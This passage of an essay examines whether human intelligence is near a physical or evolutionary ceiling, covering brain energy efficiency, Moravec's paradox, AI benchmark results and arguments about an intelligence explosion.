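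A synaptic signal also conveys more than on or off, because synapses differ in strength. If a synapse represents its strength by the number of ions that flow through it, and that number varies randomly by about its square root, then telling 256 levels apart takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. By Meier's figures, each synaptic signal uses about 100,000 molecules of ATP. So if the brain needs that much precision and has to get it by counting particles, this requirement accounts for most of the 7-million-fold gap.

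The human cortex uses far more energy sending signals along its wiring than computing. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's energy use between combining signals inside neurons and sending the results elsewhere. The abstract of their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These figures are uncertain, since an earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave 0.2 watts for computation and a 20-fold difference.

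Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computing uses about 100 million times more energy than the physical minimum. But even if computing used no energy, the cortex would save less than 3% of the 3.6 watts it uses for computing and communication. They also calculated that, counting both uses of energy, a neuron would process the most information per joule with about 2,000 successful inputs, which is close to their estimate for real neurons. The cortex therefore seems well adjusted to the wiring it has, although its computing is far from the physical limit.

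Computers can also use far more energy moving data than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (20 millionths of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much.

### The argument over brain efficiency

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain's energy efficiency was about a factor of a million from the thermodynamic limit. In 2022 Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He wanted to know how far AI could overtake people. If the brain is near the limit, a machine that matched its efficiency would have little room for further improvement in hardware.

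Cannell estimated how much power ideal components would need to do the brain's work in the same way the brain does. He estimated that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, with each wire carrying around 10 bits a second, and calculated that sending these signals would take between 0.1 and 1 watt. Synapses with 256 levels of strength would need about the same amount. He put the brain's actual power use at 10 watts, which is not far above the total.

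Cannell also argued that the brain is slow to save energy. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer chip's clock. Energy use rises with speed, so a brain that ran 1,000 times faster would need 10 kilowatts. He thought that with only 10 watts available, an enormous, slow memory is better than a tiny, fast one. He added that a much smaller brain would overheat, because it would have less surface through which to lose the same heat.

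A critic replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these limits come from engineering, not physics. A reliable switch needs a high energy barrier, but the device can in principle recover most of the energy involved when it erases the bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take less than a ten-thousandth of the energy that Cannell allowed for multiplying them with ions. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

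Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of their signals as heat, and accepted that he should have said so more often. He doubted that anyone would soon build practical computers that recover this energy. The critic is right about the physics, which matters for claims about the limits of minds in general. But Cannell's narrower claim is still relevant to brains, because neurons also lose the energy of their signals.

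Even the narrower claim depends on how precise synapses need to be. Cannell based his figure of 8 bits (256 levels) partly on the precision that artificial neural networks need, and cited measurements of real synapses that averaged about 5 bits (32 levels). At 5 bits, a synapse would need 1/64 as many ions, which would widen the gap between the brain and an ideal one. Cannell expected the most precise synapses to account for most of the total.

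*Brain Efficiency* makes a weaker argument about heat. Commenters pointed out that it uses a formula for heat lost by radiation, although flowing blood cools the brain and flowing air or water cools computers. A small computer can also pump its heat to a much larger radiator. Brains might use better cooling too, and overheating more easily on a hot day is a drawback for the body rather than a limit on thinking.

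Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, made a much stronger claim than Cannell's, that the brain uses only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum energy for computing and communication. They simulated spherical clusters of neurons and calculated how much information the timing of the impulses could carry. Extending the model to the whole brain gave 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, thousands of times Meier's count of synaptic signals. The model may describe how much information a pattern of impulses could represent, but that isn't evidence that the brain uses all of it. One of their comparisons treats impulses as distinct if their timing differs by the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, while neurons time their impulses to around a thousandth of a second.

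### More energy, more space or more time

Suppose Cannell is right and no conventional machine could do much more than the brain per joule. That would limit only one of the four things that determine how much thinking a system can do:

thinking done = operations per joule × joules per second × seconds × thinking done per operation

A machine as efficient as a brain but with a megawatt of power could do as many operations as 50,000 brains. Commenters compared brains and machines to birds and aeroplanes. Birds fly a long way on little food, but planes carry more and fly faster because fuel is cheap. Our ancestors couldn't eat 50,000 times as much food, so saving energy mattered far more to them than it does to an engineer.

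More computing power does not automatically mean better thinking, because some problems are hard to divide into parts that can be worked on at the same time. But a machine can be much larger than a human head without signals taking longer to cross it. The fastest axons carry a signal across 10 centimetres of brain in about a millisecond, while a signal moving at half the speed of light covers 150 kilometres in that time.

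What a brain can solve also depends on how much time it has. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years before he announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, and the same brain would have failed in a week. Some problem-solving methods also need thousands of steps in strict order. At around 10 milliseconds a step, 1,000 steps take a brain 10 seconds, which is too long for recognising a predator, while a chip could finish them in a fraction of a millisecond. Evolution would not have favoured such methods for vision, however few operations they needed in total.

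The last term in the equation, how much thinking each operation achieves, is probably the least understood. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. A 100-watt computer that needed 100 microseconds would use about 7 million times less energy than the person's brain. The brain's efficient synapses don't make up for this difference, because a person sorts a list through slow, conscious steps that each involve billions of signals.

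Differences between people support the same point. One of Cannell's readers mentioned the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain presumably needed about as much energy as anyone else's. Cannell replied that he had never claimed brains were optimal in every sense.

### Ten bits a second

Thinking looks much less efficient if we count what people do instead of what their neurons do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed human performance and found that people process around 10 bits of information a second in very different tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist produces about 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the preceding text makes it fairly predictable. Pressing a key harder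 or blinking doesn't add to the rate, since the text stays the same.

At 20 watts, 10 bits a second is 2 joules per bit, about 700 billion billion times Landauer's limit. Long-term memory seems slow too. Sandberg cites the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that people may learn only about a billion bits in a lifetime, or less than one bit per waking second.

In a 2025 reply, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the figure leaves out most of what the brain does. Keeping one's balance on rough ground or handling a slippery object takes constant unconscious adjustments, which involve far more than 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's figure is a better guide to deliberate choices than to the brain as a whole.

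Even for deliberate choices, a rate in bits doesn't measure how good the choices are. A chess player with 32 legal moves provides five bits by choosing one of them, whether the move wins or loses the game. A grandmaster and a beginner who play equally fast may therefore have the same rate. If 10 bits a second is a limit, it may restrict how quickly people can act on their thoughts, or how many things they can think about at once, but it doesn't limit how good an idea can be.

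### Claims about any possible mind

Some arguments for a ceiling don't depend on neurons at all. The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. In a simplified form,

intelligence = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

On this definition, someone who learns a game in three rounds is more intelligent than someone with the same background who needs three hundred. Chollet has since argued that such a ratio has an upper limit, and that people are fairly close to it. He compared improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which brings diminishing gains once the ball is nearly spherical. He accepted that even clever people fall short of the limit. He also accepted that machines could process information faster and have larger memories, but he thought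 people could get much of that benefit from tools.

Some tasks do have a limit like this. To find a number between 1 and 1,000 with yes-or-no questions, even a perfect player needs 10 questions in the worst case, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A person who halves the range each time does as well as any mind could. Nobody knows the equivalent number for learning physics or understanding a stranger, so Chollet's claim that people are near the limit is a judgement rather than a measurement. The wide differences between people also mean that the average person can't be very close to it.

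The definition also leaves out abilities that most people would count as part of being smarter. Two minds might learn equally well from each example, but one might see a million times as many examples, or keep 100 facts in mind at once instead of four. A notebook is a poor substitute for the larger memory, because people have to bring the facts back into their heads to notice how they fit together. A limit on Chollet's ratio would therefore leave plenty of room for minds that solve problems people can't.

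The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans already have unlimited reach. He starts from Alan Turing's discovery that a simple machine, given enough memory and time, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Deutsch thinks the laws of physics allow such a machine to simulate any physical process, including any brain. People can follow the machine's steps with pencil and paper, so in principle they could perform any computation that an alien or AI could. He adds that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can understand. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people could make up the difference with computers.

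The step from computing to explaining is the weakest part of the argument. A person can copy out a proof without understanding it, and a very simple machine can be universal in Turing's sense without explaining anything. People therefore need some further ability to be universal explainers. Deutsch thinks they have it, but he accepts that nobody yet knows how it works, which makes it hard to show that it has no limits.

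Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion is about what people could understand with unlimited time and memory. A home computer from the 1980s could eventually run any modern program if it had enough storage, but it would be so slow that few people would call it as capable as a modern computer. If one mind worked a million times faster than another, an hour of its reasoning would take the slower mind 114 years. People can share such work between generations, as scientists do, but only if they can divide the problem into parts small enough for one person to hold in mind and finish in a lifetime.

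## Moravec's paradox: which abilities evolution worked on longest

Nobody knows how close human reasoning is to the best possible, but attempts to give machines human abilities offer indirect evidence. If engineers can easily build a machine that outperforms people at a task, evolution probably never refined the ability behind it very far. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

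Moravec thought evolution explained the paradox. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has had time to refine those skills. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old, and called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". If he was right, reasoning feels difficult because people are bad at it, and evolution has not finished improving human intelligence.

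### Building blocks and chess pieces

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had come to a similar view by trying to build a robot that could stack children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he recalls that the project took him, Seymour Papert and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. They then wondered whether even a thousand such skills would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand. Minsky thought people overlook these skills because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

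Moravec (1991) described the same surprise at other laboratories in *The Universal Robot*. In the early 1970s, programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable. Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

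Minsky also had an explanation that doesn't involve evolution. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, he suggests that a specialty exists because someone has found a model of one small part of reality, with rules that work reliably inside it. Everyday problems aren't confined to one such part. On this account, chess was easy to automate because its rules are few and complete, not because the skill is recent.

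### Turning the paradox into a testable claim

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, proposes that selection refines an ability only if it is old and doing it better brings a large gain in fitness. He argues that the simplest version of Moravec's explanation, in which abilities are harder to automate the longer they have been evolving, doesn't account for basic communication. That ability is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions communicate badly, so selection may have done little to improve it before humans developed culture.

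Erdil also explains how evolution could refine a skill that each person has to learn. By his estimate, the brain's 100 trillion connections could store about 100 terabytes, while the human genome holds less than one gigabyte. Genes therefore can't specify each connection, but they can specify the brain's general layout and how it learns. This means a long-evolved ability is one that the brain is well designed to learn. Moravec's phrase that the brain contains "a billion years of experience" is misleading if readers take it to mean inherited knowledge.

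According to Erdil, people misjudge which tasks are hard because they compare themselves with other people. Walking and recognising a cup seem easy because nearly everyone can do them, while a top mathematician may be ten times as productive as an ordinary one. Selection would make people vary less in older skills if it had removed most of the useful variation in them. But practice could also explain the difference, since everyone spends years learning to walk and few people spend years on mathematics. Erdil recommends comparing people with the same amount of training, which is hard to do for walking.

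Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's ideas into scores for about 19,000 tasks that American workers do. Three language models rated each task on how much people differ in how well they do it, how much training data exists, how much of the know-how is hard to put into words, and how much better the brain's methods are than those of machines. Management and science scored as the easiest work to automate, and construction, farming and maintenance as the hardest. Schaal considers this consistent with the evolutionary explanation, but the study did not test that explanation, because it did not measure how old the skills were or whether machines could do the tasks. The models may also have learned about Moravec's paradox from their training text.

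### Four rival explanations

Moravec himself first blamed slow computers. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that the machines of the day were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nerves at tasks like seeing. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate on the retina. A computer would need about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to detect edges and movement as well as a retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. From 1960 to 1990, AI programs usually had about 1 MIPS, which is enough for logic puzzles but far too little for vision.

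This explains the early failures well, but computers are no longer so slow. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly what one advanced AI chip can do. The lower figure matches Moravec's. In 1991 Moravec expected robots with a billion operations a second to be cooking meals and cleaning bathrooms by 2010. Ordinary phones passed that speed long ago, but no robot can yet do general housework reliably. Something besides processing power must be holding robots back.

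A shortage of examples could explain why machines struggle with physical skills. Programs can learn to write from an enormous amount of text, but few recordings exist of the forces a hand applies while it folds a shirt. It also matters how easily a machine can check its answers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out quickly which were good. Chess and law are both recent, so evolutionary age can't explain why chess was so much easier for machines.

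Narayanan's main objection is that the paradox may come from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of these kinds:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing noughts and crosses, judging how bright a picture is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs, deciphering lost scripts |

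Across all 400 tasks, how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it is for machines. But researchers rarely talk about tasks like noughts and crosses, which are solved, or tasks like writing hit songs, on which nobody makes progress. If they ignore those two groups, the remaining 200 tasks all fit the paradox.

This objection is strong against using the paradox to forecast what machines will do next, but weaker against the evolutionary explanation, which only has to account for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Folding a shirt seems simple to an adult, yet engineers have struggled for decades to build machines that can do it, and that needs explaining even if many other tasks fit no pattern.

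### Vision and language

Computer vision was once the standard example of Moravec's paradox. Narayanan observes that people stopped citing it after 2012 and 2013, when programs became much better at recognising objects. The main ideas behind these programs dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but the programs needed fast graphics chips and many training examples. The program behind the 2012 breakthrough learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

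Vision is among the oldest human abilities, and rods come close to a physical limit. The simple version of the paradox therefore implies that machines would master vision late, after writing essays and running companies. A defender could reply that recognising objects in photographs is only one part of vision, and that judging distances while moving through a cluttered room remains hard. That may be true, but it makes the prediction vaguer. Data and computing power explain the timing of the breakthrough in object recognition more directly.

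Language fits Erdil's version better. Speech is much younger than sight, and fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots, as he would expect. But the internet also holds far more text than robot movements, so the supply of data explains the same order. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an old skill with plentiful data or a recent one with little. Vision is the clearest case of an old skill with plentiful data, and its age was a poor guide to when it would be automated. Large-scale management is a recent skill with little data. Erdil thinks that evolution has done little to prepare people for it, but expects the shortage of data to slow its automation.

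Here is how the explanations compare on some familiar abilities. The ages are rough, and "checking" means finding out quickly and with little effort whether an attempt succeeded.

| Ability | Age of the skill | Data for machines | Checking | Progress of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | Thousands of years | None needed | Easy | Far ahead of people by the 1950s |
| Chess | Under 2,000 years | Unlimited, from self-play | Easy | Beat the world champion in 1997 |
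| Recognising objects in photographs | Hundreds of millions of years | Plentiful | Easy | Breakthrough around 2012 |
| Fluent writing | Thousands of years, though speech is older | Plentiful | Partly possible | Fluent in the early 2020s |
| Housework | Millions of years for skilled hands | Scarce | Slow | Well behind people |

An ability's evolutionary age alone does not explain the result for vision, while the availability of data and the ease of checking results together fit all five examples. Five examples are too few to settle the matter, especially since it is easy to pick ones that fit in hindsight.

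### Robots in the kitchen

Housework illustrates the paradox best because it combines sight, touch, balance and skilled hands. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams programmed a simulated two-armed robot to do 50 household tasks, such as tidying rooms and preparing food. The winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly completed tasks. By contrast, a computer needs no special training to move a chess piece on a screen. The robot score is almost a year old and comes from a simulation, so it doesn't measure what the best robots can do now.

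The robots also had little to learn from, since the organisers supplied only about 1,200 hours of people steering the robot through the tasks. A toddler awake 12 hours a day gets that much experience in 100 days, and a three-year-old has had more than ten times as much. Robots also lack anything like the thousands of touch sensors in human fingertips. A robot with a child's body and a child's years of practice might learn as fast as a child, in which case the brain's methods of learning would have no special advantage.

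Driving also depends on seeing and reacting, though the machine has to control only steering and pedals, not hands. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he considers such cars much safer than human drivers now. So machines can master some jobs that depend on very old abilities, given enough time and data and a simple enough body. Narayanan warns that relying on Moravec's paradox gives people "false comfort" about robots, since robotics could advance suddenly, as computer vision did.

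### Using a computer

OSWorld, a test published in 2024, has 369 tasks for AI systems on an ordinary computer desktop. People completed 72.36% of them and the best model 12.24%. Office software should be easy for machines if only the age of a skill matters, because our ancestors never used it. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best systems had passed 85% on a revised version of the test by July 2026.

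*OSWorld 2.0*, the harder successor to OSWorld, came out in June 2026. It reports that its tasks take an average of more than 250 steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and that most require moving information between applications. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The best system in its initial evaluation completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks. *Desktop-Delta Bench* lists the recurring failures: programs lost track of the conditions they had to meet, missed information that appeared partway through, didn't check their work, and couldn't recover from changes they hadn't observed.

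Length could explain much of the drop. If a system succeeds at each step independently, it needs 99.4% success per step to finish 20.6% of 250-step tasks. At that rate, it would finish about 83% of 30-step tasks, close to the score on the older test. Real steps aren't independent, since a system can notice and fix a mistake, but the calculation shows that a system can do much worse on long tasks even if they require no abilities beyond those it uses on short ones.

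The test has two scores. As *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains, full completion counts only tasks done perfectly, while the partial score gives credit for progress. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial credit in August. The June scores were 20.6% and 54.8%, so there was practically no change. Comparing August's partial score with June's full completion score would wrongly suggest that performance had more than doubled in two months. Even comparisons using the same type of score are rough, because the official evaluations mostly let systems use only the mouse, keyboard and screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* combines these with other tools.

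The evidence from computer use fits Moravec's paradox only if the programs fail at tasks that depend on older abilities. A hunting animal has to keep its goal in mind through interruptions, so a defender could say that the programs lack an ancient skill. But if any failure can be blamed on some missing ancient skill, the theory fits every result and can't predict which tasks programs will fail. To make it testable, defenders would have to rank the abilities by age before seeing the results.

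### Did humans give up a chimpanzee's memory?

Moravec treats human reasoning as a new ability added to older ones. But our ancestors may have lost one of those older abilities in gaining it. If apes are better than people at some mental skill, that would be evidence of a trade-off inside the brain, and so of a local optimum.

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory test. Five numerals appeared at scattered points on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Guessing would succeed once in 120 tries. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% right. At 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed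 near 80%. Matsuzawa later suggested that our ancestors lost this kind of memory as they gained language.

But Ayumu had practised for much longer than the students. In 2008 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students had clearly outperformed him. If people can reach the same score with training, the original gap is not evidence that humans lost the ability.

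The replies do not rule out a smaller trade-off, since each tested only two people against one chimpanzee, Ayumu. He did better than the adult chimpanzees, including his own mother, so he may not be typical of his species. A fair comparison would give many young chimpanzees and children the same training and measure how quickly they improved. Until someone does that, the Ayumu experiment is poor evidence for a local optimum.

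### How much the paradox supports an unfinished climb

Moravec used chess to estimate how efficiently people use their brains on a modern task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec equated this with 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain, and took this as a sign that Kasparov's brain was about 1/30 efficient at chess.

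Better software suggests that figure is too high. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a strong tournament on a mobile phone while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. By Moravec's conversion this is about 320 MIPS, or 1/300,000 of the brain's computing power. The gap is far wider for arithmetic, since Moravec put a person's calculating ability at less than one instruction a second. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares mental calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, visible only while the water is calm. People can calculate for a while by concentrating hard, but an abacus works better.

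These figures are good evidence that evolution never adapted the brain to exact work with symbols. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because humans were not selected for skill at chess or long division, and doing badly at them doesn't show that the brain's design is unfinished. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues from chess that people are specialised for survival in the physical world and only seem general because they define generality by what humans can do. Planning a hunt or guessing a rival's intentions would be a fairer test of human reasoning, but no one knows the best possible score on either.

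Moravec's guess that abstract reasoning is less than 100,000 years old is also doubtful. Apes can work out some causes and effects, and our common ancestors with them lived many millions of years ago, so part of our reasoning is probably far older. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, only a new use of what animal brains already did. If so, human reasoning would benefit from hundreds of millions of years of refinement in perception and learning, and might be closer to its best than the paradox suggests.

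Modest but steady selection could raise average intelligence a great deal in 100,000 years, or about 3,400 generations, so a shortage of time doesn't by itself explain why people aren't better at reasoning. Too little time better explains the lack of new circuits, such as one for exact arithmetic, which might require many changes that are useless on their own. Moravec's paradox therefore makes it more plausible that evolution had not finished improving the brain's design, but gives little reason to think that selection was still raising average intelligence.

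## What machines show about limits on intelligence

If human ability were close to a ceiling that applies to any mind, machines built without the brain's drawbacks would stop improving at about the human level. Engineers can now begin to test this, because AI systems don't have to survive childhood or feed a body.

### Limits that machines escape

The human brain uses about 20 watts, which had to come from food that foragers could find. Food does not limit the power available to machines. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computers at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw about 1,037 megawatts, the most of any AI data centre in operation and enough to run about 52 million brains. However, a data centre divides its power among training runs and many copies of models that serve different people at the same time.

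The birth canal doesn't limit the size of machines either. Hominin brain volume took about three million years to triple. Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate at which it triples in 11 months. Greater size also slows a machine less than a brain, because signals between chips travel about a million times faster than signals in the fastest axons.

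People have one lifetime to learn, and every child starts from almost nothing. If a scientist needs 25 years of upbringing and study, a thousand new scientists need 25,000 years between them. Copying a trained AI system a thousand times takes about as long as copying its files. Yudkowsky (2013) adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that scientists sleep, spend much of the working day on other things and share ideas through slow speech. Humanity therefore puts much less thought into its hardest problems than you would expect from its population. One drawback of copying is that identical copies make the same mistakes.

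### Limits that remain

More computing power does not always bring much more ability. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so examining every sequence of *d* moves means looking at about 35ᵈ positions. A machine with 52 million times as much computing power could look only five moves further ahead, because 35⁵ is about 52 million. Good players, human or machine, gain far more by ignoring bad moves. But most computer scientists think that no shortcut can quickly solve every large scheduling or packing problem, although nobody has proved it.

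Data can also run out. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time, and nobody knows this in advance. After 100 flips, even a perfect reasoner's estimate will typically be wrong by

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 100) = 4.4 percentage points

Halving the error in an estimate of a coin's bias from 100 flips takes 400 flips in total, however clever the observer is. Limited information may also matter a lot for some abilities. If people already learn nearly everything that a stranger's face reveals about his intentions, no machine can read faces much better. Mathematics usually has no such limit, because the statement of a problem contains all the information needed to solve it.

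Many problems also require slow experiments. If a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for results, and people or machines do the rest of the work *a* times faster, then the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/a)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 times | 48 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5.0 times |
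| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

Every mind also needs energy, and Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information in both chips and neurons. All these limits apply to any mind, but nobody has shown that they prevent general reasoning from exceeding the human level.

### What brain growth implies about further gains

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better one, which could do the same in turn. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argues that it depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Suppose that each one leads to *k* further improvements on average. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement eventually produces a total of

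1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each improvement leads to an average of *k* more, one improvement produces a total of 2, counting itself, when *k* is 0.5, and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, improvements multiply until something runs out. Yudkowsky took the idea from nuclear physics, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, yet the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

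Nobody can measure *k* for intelligence, so Yudkowsky looked for clues in the evolution of the brain. A mutation might have allowed the brain to do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would then have favoured a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky concludes that additional brain tissue became more valuable as brains became better organised. Economists have noticed a similar effect with lighting, when more efficient lamps lead people to use so much more light that their bills rise.

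But brains can also grow because energy becomes easier to get. If our ancestors got better at finding and preparing food, they could use more energy for the brain, even if each extra gram brought a smaller benefit than the last. Pontzer's finding that people use more energy than chimpanzees fits this explanation equally well. Yudkowsky also accepts that the benefit of larger brains may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours.

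He also argues from the mathematics of selection. Mutations with tiny advantages usually disappear, so he reasons that evolution would have stalled if improvements to the brain had brought rapidly shrinking benefits. This argument is weak for a polygenic trait, because selection can raise the trait a long way even when drift overwhelms selection on any single variant.

Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also come from language, which allows knowledge to accumulate over generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, so an even better brain might not bring another gain of the same size. Yudkowsky replies that people may be only just over the threshold, since they can't transfer a skill directly from one head to another. The brain growth in the fossil record is reasonable evidence that our ancestors were not near a ceiling while it lasted, but it doesn't show much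 about what is possible above the present level.

### Was human intelligence a lucky accident?

Some philosophers and engineers argue that human-level intelligence can't be very hard to build, since blind evolution managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that even if intelligence like ours evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them.

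What we can learn from our own existence depends on a disputed question in probability. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether ten people will exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling view, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, because after tails only one person in a hundred would be in those rooms. On the self-indication view, your existence is also evidence for the outcome with more people, which makes the odds even again.

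The self-indication assumption makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, even without fossil evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence either way. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may seem objectionable to reach a conclusion as strong as self-indication's from so little data, so they also look for evidence that we wouldn't be certain to find just because we exist.

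The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had stayed stupid, so octopus intelligence suggests that evolution can reach that level fairly easily. In a set of slides, Shulman notes that human-level intelligence may evolve easily from that level, or the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be very unlikely. The nervous system these animals inherited from their common ancestor may also have been unusually easy to extend, which could have been a matter of luck.

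The timing of human evolution is evidence against a very unlikely last step to human intelligence. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock normally takes far longer than that, the few who succeed will tend to have opened their locks at roughly even intervals, even if some locks are much harder than others. By the same logic, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread across the whole history of life. Yudkowsky argues that the few million years between australopiths and modern humans are too short to contain one. If he is right, evolution met no great obstacle just below the human level. A hard ceiling just above it would then be a coincidence, though this reasoning can't exclude one.

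Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with 10²⁵ neurons (a rough figure for all the animals alive at one time), would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. Epoch AI puts the leading data centre of June 2025 at the equivalent of 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or very roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 30 billion times slower than even the lowest estimate requires. But engineers can skip most of this work, because much of evolution's effort went into things other than thinking, such as immune systems. They can also avoid environments so deadly that animals die before they benefit from learning.

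### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised, so humans are good at being human just as octopuses are good at being octopuses. He also thought that people's surroundings limit them more than their brains do, since people with exceptional IQs rarely achieve exceptional power, and a brilliant child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. He claimed that science advances at a steady pace even though it improves its own tools. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but argues that improving one part turns another into the bottleneck.

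Yudkowsky answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no method of solving problems beats chance on average across every possible problem. Yudkowsky objected that the real world contains patterns, while most of those possible problems do not. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance that the next flip is heads as

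(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. Always predicting a 73% chance works slightly better for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin and much better on most others. A person can also notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. Some minds can therefore be more general than others in our world, and the theorem gives no reason to think human minds are the most general.

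The most intelligent people are also poor evidence about how intelligent a mind can be, because all humans share the same basic brain design. If a new mental faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Selection could hardly build such a faculty until most of its genes were common, so nobody is born with a complex ability that everyone else lacks. Limits on the most intelligent people therefore need not apply to other designs. Yudkowsky points out that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to predict from this that no human could walk on the Moon.

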